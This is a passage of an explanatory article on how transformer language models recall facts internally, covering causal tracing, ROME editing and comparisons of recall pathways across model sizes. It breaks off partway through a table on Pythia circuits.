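# How large and small language models retrieve facts internally, and how to compare them

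## How does a language model produce a factual answer?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "The capital of France is", a model that holds the fact gives a high probability to "Paris". The prompt does not contain that word, so the information comes from the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for facts that a model can supply this way.

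Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside such networks. Researchers in this field try to trace the pathway of a fact, which is the sequence of internal parts and text positions that information passes through from the prompt to the answer. They have done much of this work in small models, which are easier to analyze, and large models may not use the same pathways.

Studies of this kind split a fact into three parts. In "The capital of France is Paris", France is the subject, "capital of" is the relation and Paris is the object.

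### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The capital of France is" makes five tokens in GPT-2, a model family that OpenAI released in 2019, while a rarer name such as "Pietro Mennea" breaks into four fragments. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. Every layer changes it by addition:

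new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares it to a bank of sliders that the layers push up or down, with one slider for each property the model can represent.

Several attention heads produce the attention output. Each head gives the current and earlier positions a weight, transforms the vectors there with a fixed matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the vector at the current position. Only the heads carry information from one token to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

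In the France prompt, the model produces the answer at the position of "is", one position after the country's name. Some attention head therefore has to move information about France from "France" to "is". Researchers disagree about whether it moves just the name or the finished answer.

### The three-step account

The standard description comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They examined the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), each on about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly.

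The pathway begins with enrichment, in which MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token, here "France". Geva and colleagues showed this by applying the model's final conversion step to vectors in the middle of the network and listing the fifty highest-scoring words. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". In the upper layers, close to half of the fifty words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. That share fell by about 88 per cent when the researchers switched off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2, compared with less than 30 per cent when they switched off attention instead.

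Information about the relation, meanwhile, moves to the final position. The evidence comes from attention knockout, which prevents one position from attending to another in chosen layers. This shows where information travels, whereas causal tracing, an older method, shows where it is located. Cutting the final position off from the relation tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent, and cutting it off from the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60 per cent. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, which is why the steps are put in this order. The size of the effect needs some caution because these models depend heavily on whatever token comes first in the text. When Geva and colleagues left that token connected, the 60 per cent drop shrank to 40.

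In the last step, extraction, attention heads at the final position in the later layers take one attribute out of the enriched subject vector. For 68 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2 and 77 per cent in GPT-J, the attention output of at least one layer had the eventual answer as its top word. The figures for MLPs were 31 and 41 per cent. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject vector, so attention was not just copying the top-ranked word. Some heads held the necessary pairs in their own matrices. One GPT-2 head, for example, linked "Korea" to "Seoul" and "Norwegian" to "Oslo". For nearly a third of GPT-2's correct answers, no extraction by attention was visible, so the three steps describe the usual route, and the model may also use others.

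In "The capital of France is", the relation comes before the subject, so enrichment could in principle add only the capital to the vector at "France", but work at Google DeepMind suggests that it adds more. The company's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. The model has 2.8 billion parameters and belongs to the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but share their training data. The first two layers joined the pieces of an athlete's name, the next five MLPs looked up the person, and a head in layer 16 read out the sport. A simple classifier built from that head's weights identified the sport for 98 per cent of the athletes, and it still worked fairly well when the model received the name alone. The lookup therefore seems to run whenever the name appears, although three sports are a narrow base for a claim about facts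 in general.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives a rival account of the last step, in which the model passes the subject as an "argument" to an implicit function. A head moves "France" to the final position, and a later MLP turns the country into the answer. Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, traced "The official language of France is" through GPT-2 medium and found something in between. The output of the head that attended to "France" already contained "French", and "France" had almost no probability at the final position, which favours extraction. But "French" became the top candidate only after an MLP about two-thirds of the way up combined this output with that of a head that promoted "language". A few later heads then raised the probability of "French" further.

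### The answer as a sum

That combination of partial signals is the main subject of Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*. Because every part writes to the residual stream by addition, and the last conversion to scores is nearly linear, one can calculate how much each part contributes directly to the score of each word. Chughtai and colleagues did this in Pythia 2.8B and found four kinds of contribution:

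- Subject heads attend to the subject and raise words connected with it, whatever the relation. A head that takes "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" does so even in a prompt about his country.
- Relation heads attend to the relation and raise many words of the right type. For "England has the capital city of", the two strongest raised "city" and "London", and one of them also raised "Paris", "Delhi" and "Dublin".
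- Mixed heads attend to both and make both kinds of contribution.
- MLPs at the final position mostly behave like relation heads, raising a whole class of possible answers.

For example, suppose one head adds 2 points each to "Paris", "French" and "Europe", and another adds 2 points each to "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid". "Paris" then has the highest total, with 4 points against 2 for each of the other words, even though neither head alone singled it out.

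Across the data set, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24, mixed heads 27 and MLPs 30, after the authors excluded several parts of the model that lowered that score. For capital cities, they also removed each group's direct contribution in turn. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose by 67 per cent without the subject heads, 206 without the relation heads, 91 without the mixed heads and 223 without the MLPs. These loss figures come from ten of the 106 handwritten prompts, and the authors concede that the boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary.

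This account agrees with the three-step account about enrichment but differs about selection. In the three-step account, once the relation has reached the final position, it determines which attribute the heads take from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, and all of them dealt with countries. Most subject heads extracted the same kind of attribute whatever the relation, and the right answer scored highest because relation heads and MLPs had also raised its score. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which researchers isolated the relation information at the final token and transplanted it into other prompts. That result fits both accounts, since both need the relation to arrive there separately.

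If a model produces an answer by adding up contributions from four groups of parts, a larger model could keep all four and change only how much each contributes. Comparisons of model sizes have to allow for this, because researchers looking for a single decisive part might mistake the change for a new pathway.

### What "large" and "small" mean here

Size means the number of parameters, and "large" and "small" are relative. GPT-J, for example, is larger than GPT-2 but smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model. Most published comparisons use models with about 70 million to 70 billion parameters and downloadable weights, because tracing a pathway requires access to the values inside the network. The largest commercial models are outside this range, so the results may not apply to them.

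More parameters can mean more layers, wider vectors or both. GPT-J has four times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model above but 20 fewer layers, so its extra parameters come from wider vectors. Extra layers give a model more successive steps, so it can assemble an answer later or in more stages, while wider vectors can each hold more properties at once.

A larger model can also hold more facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) searched for the smallest MLP that would let a transformer recall a given set of facts, and found that the required size grew with the set. Google DeepMind's team chose Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could do the athlete task competently for a large number of people. Storing more facts need not change the pathway, though, and may not even require much growth. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel,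 Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proved that a one-layer transformer can store random facts in the subjects' vectors, with a small MLP that picks out the requested attribute. The required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This proof does not describe a full-sized model, but it does undercut the assumption that more facts must mean proportionally bigger MLPs.

The direct evidence so far on whether this mechanism changes with model size consists of two conflicting hints. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall* reports that its findings in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) generally held in models up to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Chughtai and colleagues, however, saw a change between Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B. In the smaller model, relation heads raised the scores of all sports about equally. In the larger one, a relation head often favoured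 the right sport while attending only to the relation tokens. This preference disappeared when they blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, so the head was evidently using information about the athlete that had already moved to the relation tokens.

### Five ways in which two pathways can match or differ

Whether that counts as a different pathway depends on how we define "the same". *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes for deciding whether two models share a mechanism: its function, its position, its relations to other parts, when it appears in training, and its place in weight space. At a minimum, the two mechanisms must have the same function. An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so it doesn't help with the comparison. For comparing how fully trained models recall facts,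 the first three axes are the most useful, and the studies above suggest some further distinctions.

Two models match in their stages if both enrich the subject, bring in the relation and extract the answer, in that order. Trott's functional and relational axes both fall under this comparison. The detour in Pythia 6.9B would count as an added stage.

**Relative depth** is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Geva and colleagues took their examples of enriched subjects from layer 40 in GPT-2 and layer 22 in GPT-J, which have similar relative depths of 0.83 and 0.79. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged at nearly the same point in training across runs and models, but their layer varied even between runs of the same model. A difference in depth between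 a small and a large model therefore means little unless it exceeds the difference between two runs of the same model.

Attention can perform the same stage of factual recall in one model that MLPs perform in another. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen models rely more on attention for such a stage than some other models do.

Yao and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium and large retrieve facts over many layers, with the correct answer rising gradually in the ranking of possible outputs. In TinyLLaMA, a small model with the Llama architecture, the correct answer rose sharply within a few layers. The researchers suspect that a difference in knowledge capacity explains this, but the models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

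**The balance between memory and prompt.** The answers discussed so far come from the parameters alone, but a prompt can also supply an answer. If the prompt first states that the capital of France is Lyon, a model can copy "Lyon" or fall back on "Paris", and two models with identical recall mechanisms could still differ in which source they use. Copying also relies on components of its own. When Yao and colleagues put a worked example before a question, new attention heads joined the circuit and mostly attended to the example. Removing these heads sharply lowered the probability of the right answer.

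## What does causal mediation analysis measure?

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate step and the part that bypasses it. For example, suppose a drug prevents strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly by thinning the blood. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a variable between the cause and the outcome.

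- The total effect is the change in the risk of a stroke when patients take the drug.
- The indirect effect through blood pressure is the change in risk if patients did not take the drug but had the blood pressure that it would have given them.
- The direct effect is the change in risk if patients took the drug but their blood pressure stayed as it was.

Nobody can give an untreated patient the blood pressure that a drug would have produced, so statisticians estimate direct and indirect effects from data and assumptions. In a neural network, however, a researcher can overwrite an internal value and let the computation continue. The cause is the prompt, the outcome is the probability of an answer, and the mediator can be a single neuron, an attention head, an MLP's output or the whole vector at one token. To measure an indirect effect, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, sets the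 mediator to the value it takes on a different prompt, and records how much the answer's probability changes. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the prompt but keeps the mediator at its original value.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) traces these definitions to Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Judea Pearl in 2001. The survey's 2024 version credits Jesse Vig and colleagues with popularising the approach for language models in 2020, when they gave neurons and attention heads causal scores in a study of gender bias. The approach is now a standard tool, and interpretability researchers also call it activation patching (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026, *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*).

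In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In a language model they may not, because a transformer is not linear. The indirect effects of all the parts also don't add up to 100 per cent, because parts on the same route carry the same information, which is counted in the vector at one layer and again in the vector at the next.

### Causal tracing, step by step

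The best-known application of causal mediation analysis to facts is causal tracing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-2 XL, the GPT-2 model that Geva and colleagues later examined. Causal tracing runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the vector at every token after every layer.
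2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same prompt, but the researchers add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run with one change. At a single token and layer, the researchers put back the vector saved from the clean run, and the model computes everything after that point from the mixture of clean and noisy values.

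Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where a clean vector rescues the answer. If P is the probability of the correct answer in each run, then:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

normalised effect = indirect effect ÷ total effect

The average indirect effect is the mean of the indirect effect over all prompts. Meng and colleagues also tried the direct effect but, like Vig and colleagues before them, found it noisy and uninformative.

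Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.44 after one vector is restored. The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the indirect effect is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. The normalised effect is 0.34 ÷ 0.80 = 0.425, so restoring the vector recovered 42.5 per cent of the probability lost to the noise.

For a fact that the model is less sure of, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.185, the indirect effect is only 0.085, but the normalised effect is again 0.425. Without normalisation, a model that is more confident in its answers can seem to have stronger mediators. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, normalise the effect for each fact because the gap between the clean and corrupted runs varied widely between their models. However, the normalised effect becomes unstable when that gap is small.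 With probabilities of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.13, it is 1.5, and a few such prompts can distort an average. A later section discusses which measure suits a comparison across model sizes.

### What Meng and colleagues found

They traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run, and the noise lowered it to about 8.5 per cent, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. At a third of that strength, the drop in probability was too small to work with.

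Restoration had large effects at two sites. The effect at the final token in the last layers was unsurprising, because the model computes its answer from that position. The new finding was the effect at the last subject token in the middle layers. Restoring only that token's vector at layer 15 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the total effect, even though the rest of the subject was still noisy.

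The researchers then restored only what the MLPs or the attention heads had added. Restoring one layer's contribution made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention had the larger effect at the end of the prompt. Restoring ten layers together makes the location less precise, because the MLP peak that the paper places at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22.

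Recall usually happens at the last subject token, but the average includes some exceptions. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". In both cases, an earlier word already identified the company.

The pattern has held up well in other models. Modica and colleagues found it in Llama 2 and in SpiritLM, which other researchers built on Llama 2 to handle both text and speech. But the effects in SpiritLM were much weaker and more diffuse when the prompts were spoken instead of written, so a trace depends on the form of the input as well as on the model. Park and Jo found the same early site in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. The site is therefore not a by-product of generating text from left to right.

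### The severing test

When researchers restore a vector at layer 10, they also change what every later layer at that token receives. The vector could help because it already contains the Space Needle's location, or only because it identifies the building clearly enough for later MLPs to look up the location.

Meng and colleagues separated these possibilities by severing the MLPs. They restored the clean vector again, but held the MLP outputs at the subject token to their values from the corrupted run. The vector could still reach the end of the prompt through attention, but it could no longer change the MLP outputs at its own token. Vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

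So the early vectors are useful only if the middle MLPs process them, and most of that processing is complete before the higher layers. This fits the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues described a year later. This result is also better evidence than the first map, which could show only where clean information helps, not which parts had to process it.

### Restoring, removing, cutting and isolating

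Causal tracing restores one part of a damaged run to its clean state. A large effect shows that the part is sufficient to partly restore the answer in that setting, but the effect depends on which words are noised. Noise on "The Space Needle" leaves the words "is in downtown" intact, so a part that responds only to the relation works normally in all three runs and scores zero. This test would largely miss the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, even though those heads contribute substantially to the answer.

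Ablation instead starts with the clean run and removes a part to test whether the answer depends on it. Restoration and ablation can disagree without either being wrong. If two heads both carry "Paris" and either one is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but removing one does nothing. If both heads are required, restoring one does nothing, but removing one destroys the answer. Later parts of the model may also compensate for a removed part, an effect called self-repair that a later section covers.

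To "remove" a part, researchers set its output to zero, replace it with an average over many prompts, or add noise to it. Mueller and colleagues warn that these operations identify different parts. Replacing the output with an average removes only what is particular to the current prompt and keeps what is common to all the prompts. Setting it to zero removes both, and may put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

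Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues used, tests connections between tokens. It can show that the model's output depends on information passing from the subject to the final token in certain layers, but not whether that information is the finished answer or just the subject's name.

Circuit discovery tests a whole subgraph, which is a set of parts and the connections between them. Mueller and colleagues describe a common algorithm, ACDC (automated circuit discovery), that works backwards from the output. It looks for the parts with a large indirect effect on the answer, then for the parts with a large effect on those, and so on towards the prompt. This takes many runs, so faster methods estimate each effect from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each internal value.

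The researcher then checks whether the circuit is faithful, meaning it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is corrupted. The complete network would pass this test trivially, so a useful circuit must also be small. A small, faithful circuit may not be the only one. If the network contains two routes to "Paris", either might pass.

### From carrying a fact to storing it

All of these methods change activations, the values a model computes anew for each prompt. A fact that persists across prompts must be stored in the weights. Meng and colleagues went beyond activations when they proposed that the weights of the middle MLPs store facts about the subject. They tested this by editing the weights with a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

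ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory. The subject produces a key k, and the matrix turns it into a value v, which the MLP adds to the residual stream: Wk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here k\* is the Space Needle's key, and C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Using C lets the method disturb other memories as little as possible. The column Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the value the researchers want and the value the matrix currently gives.

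On 10,000 test records, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. This result alone is weak evidence of where the old fact was stored, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 per cent. Meng and colleagues relied more on a harder test using false statements. In that test, ROME's edits also worked on rephrased prompts and didn't change answers about other subjects, while each rival method achieved only one of the two.

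Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption more directly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, an edit at a layer with a large tracing effect should work better than an edit at a layer with a small one. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. They scored an edit by how far it moved the new answer's probability towards 1, and used the normalised effect as their tracing score.

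At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but an edit in layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

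ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the failure of that one layer, and tracing may have had little left to explain. But the result stood when they repeated the analysis with other editing methods, other measures of success, a second data set and GPT-2 XL. They also changed the task, for instance to erasing a fact or strengthening it. The tracing effect added the most explained variance in an artificial task called fact forcing, in which the edit has to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, as in causal tracing. Even there, it added only about 3 percentage points.

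Their explanation is that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. When GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", words connected with South Africa first entered the ten most likely candidates at layer 39. The researchers then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, and "Germany" was the top candidate by layer 24. If the edit had rewritten the original memory, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. In this one example, the edit seems instead to have added a second fact that takes effect at an earlier layer.

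Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of the last subject token, which is also where ROME works best. In their view, tracing measures where a model's representations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt. That is what we need to know to compare pathways in small and large models. But a tracing effect that peaks at a higher layer in the larger model does not show that the larger model stores the fact there.

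### The dispute since 2023

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether changing a site and seeing the expected change in the model's behaviour shows that the behaviour is localized there. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used classifiers to pick 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. Adjusting those heads made the model more truthful, whereas adjusting 16 random heads mostly did not. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible adjustment at each site, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective on their own.

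The experiment did not involve factual recall or causal tracing, so it does not directly refute Meng and colleagues. It does show that a successful edit at one site means little unless the same effort goes into editing other sites for comparison.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) had already made comparisons of that kind in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, and they found support for localisation, but not for causal tracing. They agree with Hase and colleagues that editing the sites causal tracing selects often works no better than updating the entire model. They argue that methods which measure only the output tend to select the parts of the model that extract and format an answer. Editing those parts can block the old answer for one kind of prompt but leave it intact in the subject's vector, so the model can still retrieve it when the question is worded differently.

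So the researchers chose MLPs by their function. For athletes and their sports, they trained classifiers to read the sport from each layer and selected the layers where accuracy rose steeply. For more varied facts, they used path patching, which corrupts a single path between two parts of the model, and selected the MLPs that contributed most to the answer through the extraction parts. They then fine-tuned only the selected MLPs in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with random MLPs and all MLPs together as controls. The edits to the selected MLPs held up better when the question became multiple-choice. When the researchers retrained an edited model on half of the original facts, the other half was also less likely to come back.

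This is the best evidence that location matters for editing, and it depends on a stricter definition of success. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer was gone, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether the model gave the new one, which editing any of many layers can achieve. However, Guo and colleagues overstate the contrast between their method and output tracing, because path patching also measures an effect on the output, though along a narrower route.

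Work from 2026 has mostly strengthened the case against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. One fixed layer per model and data set usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each individual fact. On WikiBio, where the fixed layer fell furthest short of that standard, its accuracy was still 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 in Gemma3-12B, against 0.69 and 0.68 for layers chosen by causal mediation analysis. The comparison favors the fixed layer because the researchers picked it by trying every layer on the same test facts, but they report that layers picked on separate data also work well. If one layer suits most facts, the best place to edit depends more on the model than on where a particular fact is stored.

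Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so they chose layers by testing them directly. *Moir* (2026) still relies on tracing, using it in six model configurations to select the seven consecutive layers with the largest summed indirect effect. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3. Edits at traced layers scored 95.2 for reliability, compared with 94.8 for edits at the last three layers and 96.0 for choosing layers separately for each input. Differences this small are weak evidence that tracing finds better layers to edit.

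Rewording a prompt can also move the peak of a trace. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings, and the peak fell at layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle, it fell at layer 18 with "is located in downtown" and at layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". They tried only a handful of prompts, so these shifts may not be typical. But eight layers is a sixth of that model's depth, and a shift of this size between a small and a large model would mean little if the researchers had worded the prompts differently for each.

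## Does the route to a fact stay the same as a model family grows?

In the models researchers have compared so far, factual recall goes through much the same stages at every size, though the layers where these stages peak vary. But few of these comparisons involve models that differ only in size, and the most systematic one doesn't test factual recall.

The effect of size is best studied within a model family, a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes with a shared design and, ideally, the same training data. Models from different families differ in many other ways, so a difference in how they retrieve facts may have nothing to do with size.

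### Causal traces from 334 million to 20 billion parameters

Meng and colleagues did most of their causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, but they repeated it in GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (774 million) and two EleutherAI models, GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). For the EleutherAI models, they reused the GPT-2 XL prompts, dropped any that the larger model completed differently, and adjusted the noise to the scale of each model's token vectors.

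The same two sites appeared in all five models: MLPs at the last subject token and attention at the final token of the prompt. The peak layers differed between models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the effect at the last subject token peaked at a relative depth of 0.31 for whole vectors and 0.35 for MLPs, and the effect of attention at the final token peaked at 0.67. Meng and colleagues published the other models' peaks only as graphs, without the numbers needed to check whether relative depth stays constant.

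The bigger models also showed some differences. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers had a clearer effect at the last subject token. In GPT-NeoX, restoring a vector before that token made the right answer less likely, whereas in the GPT-2 models it did very little. The attention layers with strong effects also came earlier in the stack.

Meng and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer layers has to gather the pieces of a name in just one or two of them. That could explain GPT-J, which has 28 layers, but GPT-NeoX has 44, only four fewer than GPT-2 XL. Both of these EleutherAI models also arrange attention and MLPs differently within each layer, which could have the same result. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that the role of attention varies between families, so the different arrangement is at least as plausible an explanation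 as size. Only the three GPT-2 models differ mainly in size, and the largest has less than five times as many parameters as the smallest.

Peak layers are also unreliable for comparing models, because the layers that matter most vary from fact to fact within one model. When Meng and colleagues chose the best ten consecutive MLPs separately for each fact in GPT-2 XL, restoring them raised the right answer's probability to 23.6 per cent on average, close to the clean run's 27.0 per cent. Restoring the best fixed location for all facts raised it to only 15.0 per cent. Part of this gap is a statistical artefact, since picking the highest of many noisy values inflates the result. Still, the average peak depends on which facts are sampled, so two models can have different peaks simply because researchers traced them on different facts.

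Another problem appears in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), where causal traces of the Space Needle's location show groups of neighbouring layers with broadly similar effects. Within a group, the probability of "Seattle" rose and fell from one layer to the next without a clear trend. Which layer in a group has the highest value is therefore partly a matter of chance, so comparing ranges of layers makes more sense than comparing single peaks. However, this experiment covers only one fact.

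*Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats Meng and colleagues' severing test on a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. The gap between the effects of severing the MLPs and severing attention was largest in layers 3 to 10 of 26, or relative depths of about 0.12 to 0.38. In GPT-2 XL, the ten MLPs with the largest combined effect were at depths of 0.27 to 0.46. The ranges overlap, although they come from different measurements. Repeating the test on larger Gemma 2 models would show whether the range moves as the family grows.

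### A closer comparison of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues made their two models easier to compare by scaling the intervention to the number of layers. They blocked attention in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL (19 per cent of its depth) and five at a time in GPT-J (18 per cent). In both models, information about the relation arrived before information about the subject.

A second method gave a consistent result. The researchers multiplied each vector by the gradient of the answer's score to estimate roughly how much the vector contributes to that score. The relation tokens contributed mainly in the first few layers. The subject tokens kept contributing until about two-thirds of the way up in both models (around layer 32 in GPT-2 XL and layer 19 in GPT-J).

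GPT-J's parts held more information than GPT-2 XL's. Even before the first layer, an average of 28.6 per cent of the fifty top-scoring words for the best of a subject's token vectors were related to the subject in GPT-J, compared with 19.3 per cent in GPT-2 XL. GPT-J's attention heads also held more facts in their weights. When attention extracted the answer, GPT-J had a head whose weights linked the subject to that answer in 39.3 per cent of cases, compared with 30.2 per cent for GPT-2 XL.

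A larger model might well store more in its token vectors and heads, but this comparison can't show that size is the reason. GPT-J was also trained on different text, has wider vectors and fewer layers, and computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so an MLP doesn't receive the attention output of its own layer. The similarities are more informative than the differences, because if the order of the stages stays the same when size, shape, training data and design all change at once, it probably doesn't depend much on any of them.

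In Pythia 6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues saw an extra step in which information about an athlete first moved to the relation tokens. This is better evidence that the route changes with size, because the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which lacks that step, has the same training data and basic design. But they saw the step only for athletes and their sports, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

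### Attention to the subject in Llama 2

Most of these experiments use only facts that the model gets right, which leaves out much of what separates small models from large ones. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) included the errors. They studied Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. They compared the sizes on questions about basketball players' birth years, from a set of 13,631. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 18 per cent correctly. All three models did better on famous players, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones on obscure players.

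For each question, the researchers measured the size of the vector that attention moved from the player's name to the final token, and added up the sizes over all layers. They used whichever token of the name gave the largest value, because that wasn't always the name's last token. For Kelly Oubre Jr., for example, the smallest model took much more from "Oubre" than from "Jr.".

Models were more likely to answer correctly when the name contributed more. In pairwise comparisons, both models usually answered correctly when the name's contribution was relatively large in both, and both usually failed when it was small in both. When the contribution was relatively larger in the larger model, that model was often the only one to answer correctly.

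At all three sizes, correct answers go together with a strong contribution from the subject. The paper's summary, that larger models pay more attention and succeed more, goes a little too far, because the researchers divided each model's contributions by the highest value in the data set. The comparison can therefore show that a question ranks higher in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one, but not that the larger model moves more information overall.

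Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't patch or block anything, so their work is not causal mediation analysis and doesn't establish that the contribution causes the correct answer. A player's fame could explain both. The training data contains more text about famous players, so a famous player's name may produce a richer vector, which gives a larger contribution and also makes the answer easier to find. Attention weights alone predicted how famous a player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in every model.

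They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the attention weights whether an answer would be wrong. In the two smaller models, the weights from the first half of the layers were enough for most data sets. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the classifier did slightly worse without the later layers. The largest model may therefore do more of the relevant computation in the second half of its layers.

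However, the 70-billion-parameter model differs from the other two in more than size. It uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, and the researchers ran it at 8-bit precision so that it would fit on one graphics processor. They argue that the shared keys and values do not affect their analysis, and cite earlier work that found little or no loss from 8-bit precision. Even so, a small difference that appears only in the model with both changes is weak evidence that size has an effect.

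### Circuits in the Pythia family

The Pythia family allows a cleaner comparison. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It also tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion parameters, but finding circuits in the two largest would have taken too much computing power.

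For each model, they scored every connection with a gradient method and then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They did this for four tasks at 154 points during training. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a model's size and the average number of attention heads and MLPs in its circuit.

| Task | Example prompt | Expected answer | Correlation with model size |
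|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | 0.72 |
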